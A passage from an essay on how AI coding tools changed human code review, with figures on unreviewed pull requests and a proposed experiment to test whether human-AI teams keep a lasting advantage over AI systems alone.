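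These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The share without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of such pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew only about 1.7-fold. People did more checking than before, but machines did about two-thirds of the additional reviews.

Other companies have had the same problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but review took 91 per cent longer. Some firms have responded by removing people from review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the software company StrongDM that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".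 Other developers argue that a person must remain responsible for every change.

Once machines become fast, Licklider's division of labour leads to a choice between keeping the human share of the work and going faster. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly chose to go faster.

Reducing human review has done no obvious harm so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Both figures would probably have increased if less review had let in many more serious mistakes. These measures can miss faults that take months to appear, and they don't show whether people still understand the code. But if later studies find no hidden damage, much of the human checking added little.

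### What a lasting advantage would look like

The results show that developers work faster with AI than without it. Almost everyone in the debate expects that, so it doesn't favour the integration view over forecasts of machines alone. To support the integration view, studies would have to show that people working with AI do better than the best AI system working alone, and that this advantage lasts as the systems improve.

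Researchers could test this by giving the same kinds of work to people, to AI and to teams of both, then repeating the comparison with each new generation of models. The teams should have months to practise and be free to divide the work as they like, because the experiments on division of labour and the slow gains at the software company suggest that both matter. If the integration view is right, the teams' lead should hold steady or grow. If human help is only a stage in the development of machines, the lead should shrink towards zero, as it seems to have done in chess.

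A supporter could object that the test defines the task too narrowly. When machines take over one kind of work, people can move to another, so the combined system might keep its lead even though people lose their advantage in every particular task. Programmers who stop writing code, for example, can decide what to build. This is the most plausible way for people to remain important, and evidence from chess can't rule it out because chess players can't switch to a different task. But people would have to keep finding work in which their judgement improves the result, and learn that work faster than the next model does.

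Software companies could begin with code review. They could randomly choose which AI-written changes a person checks, wait a year, and count the faults in each group. If human review prevented as many faults with each new model as it had with the last, people would be making a lasting contribution.
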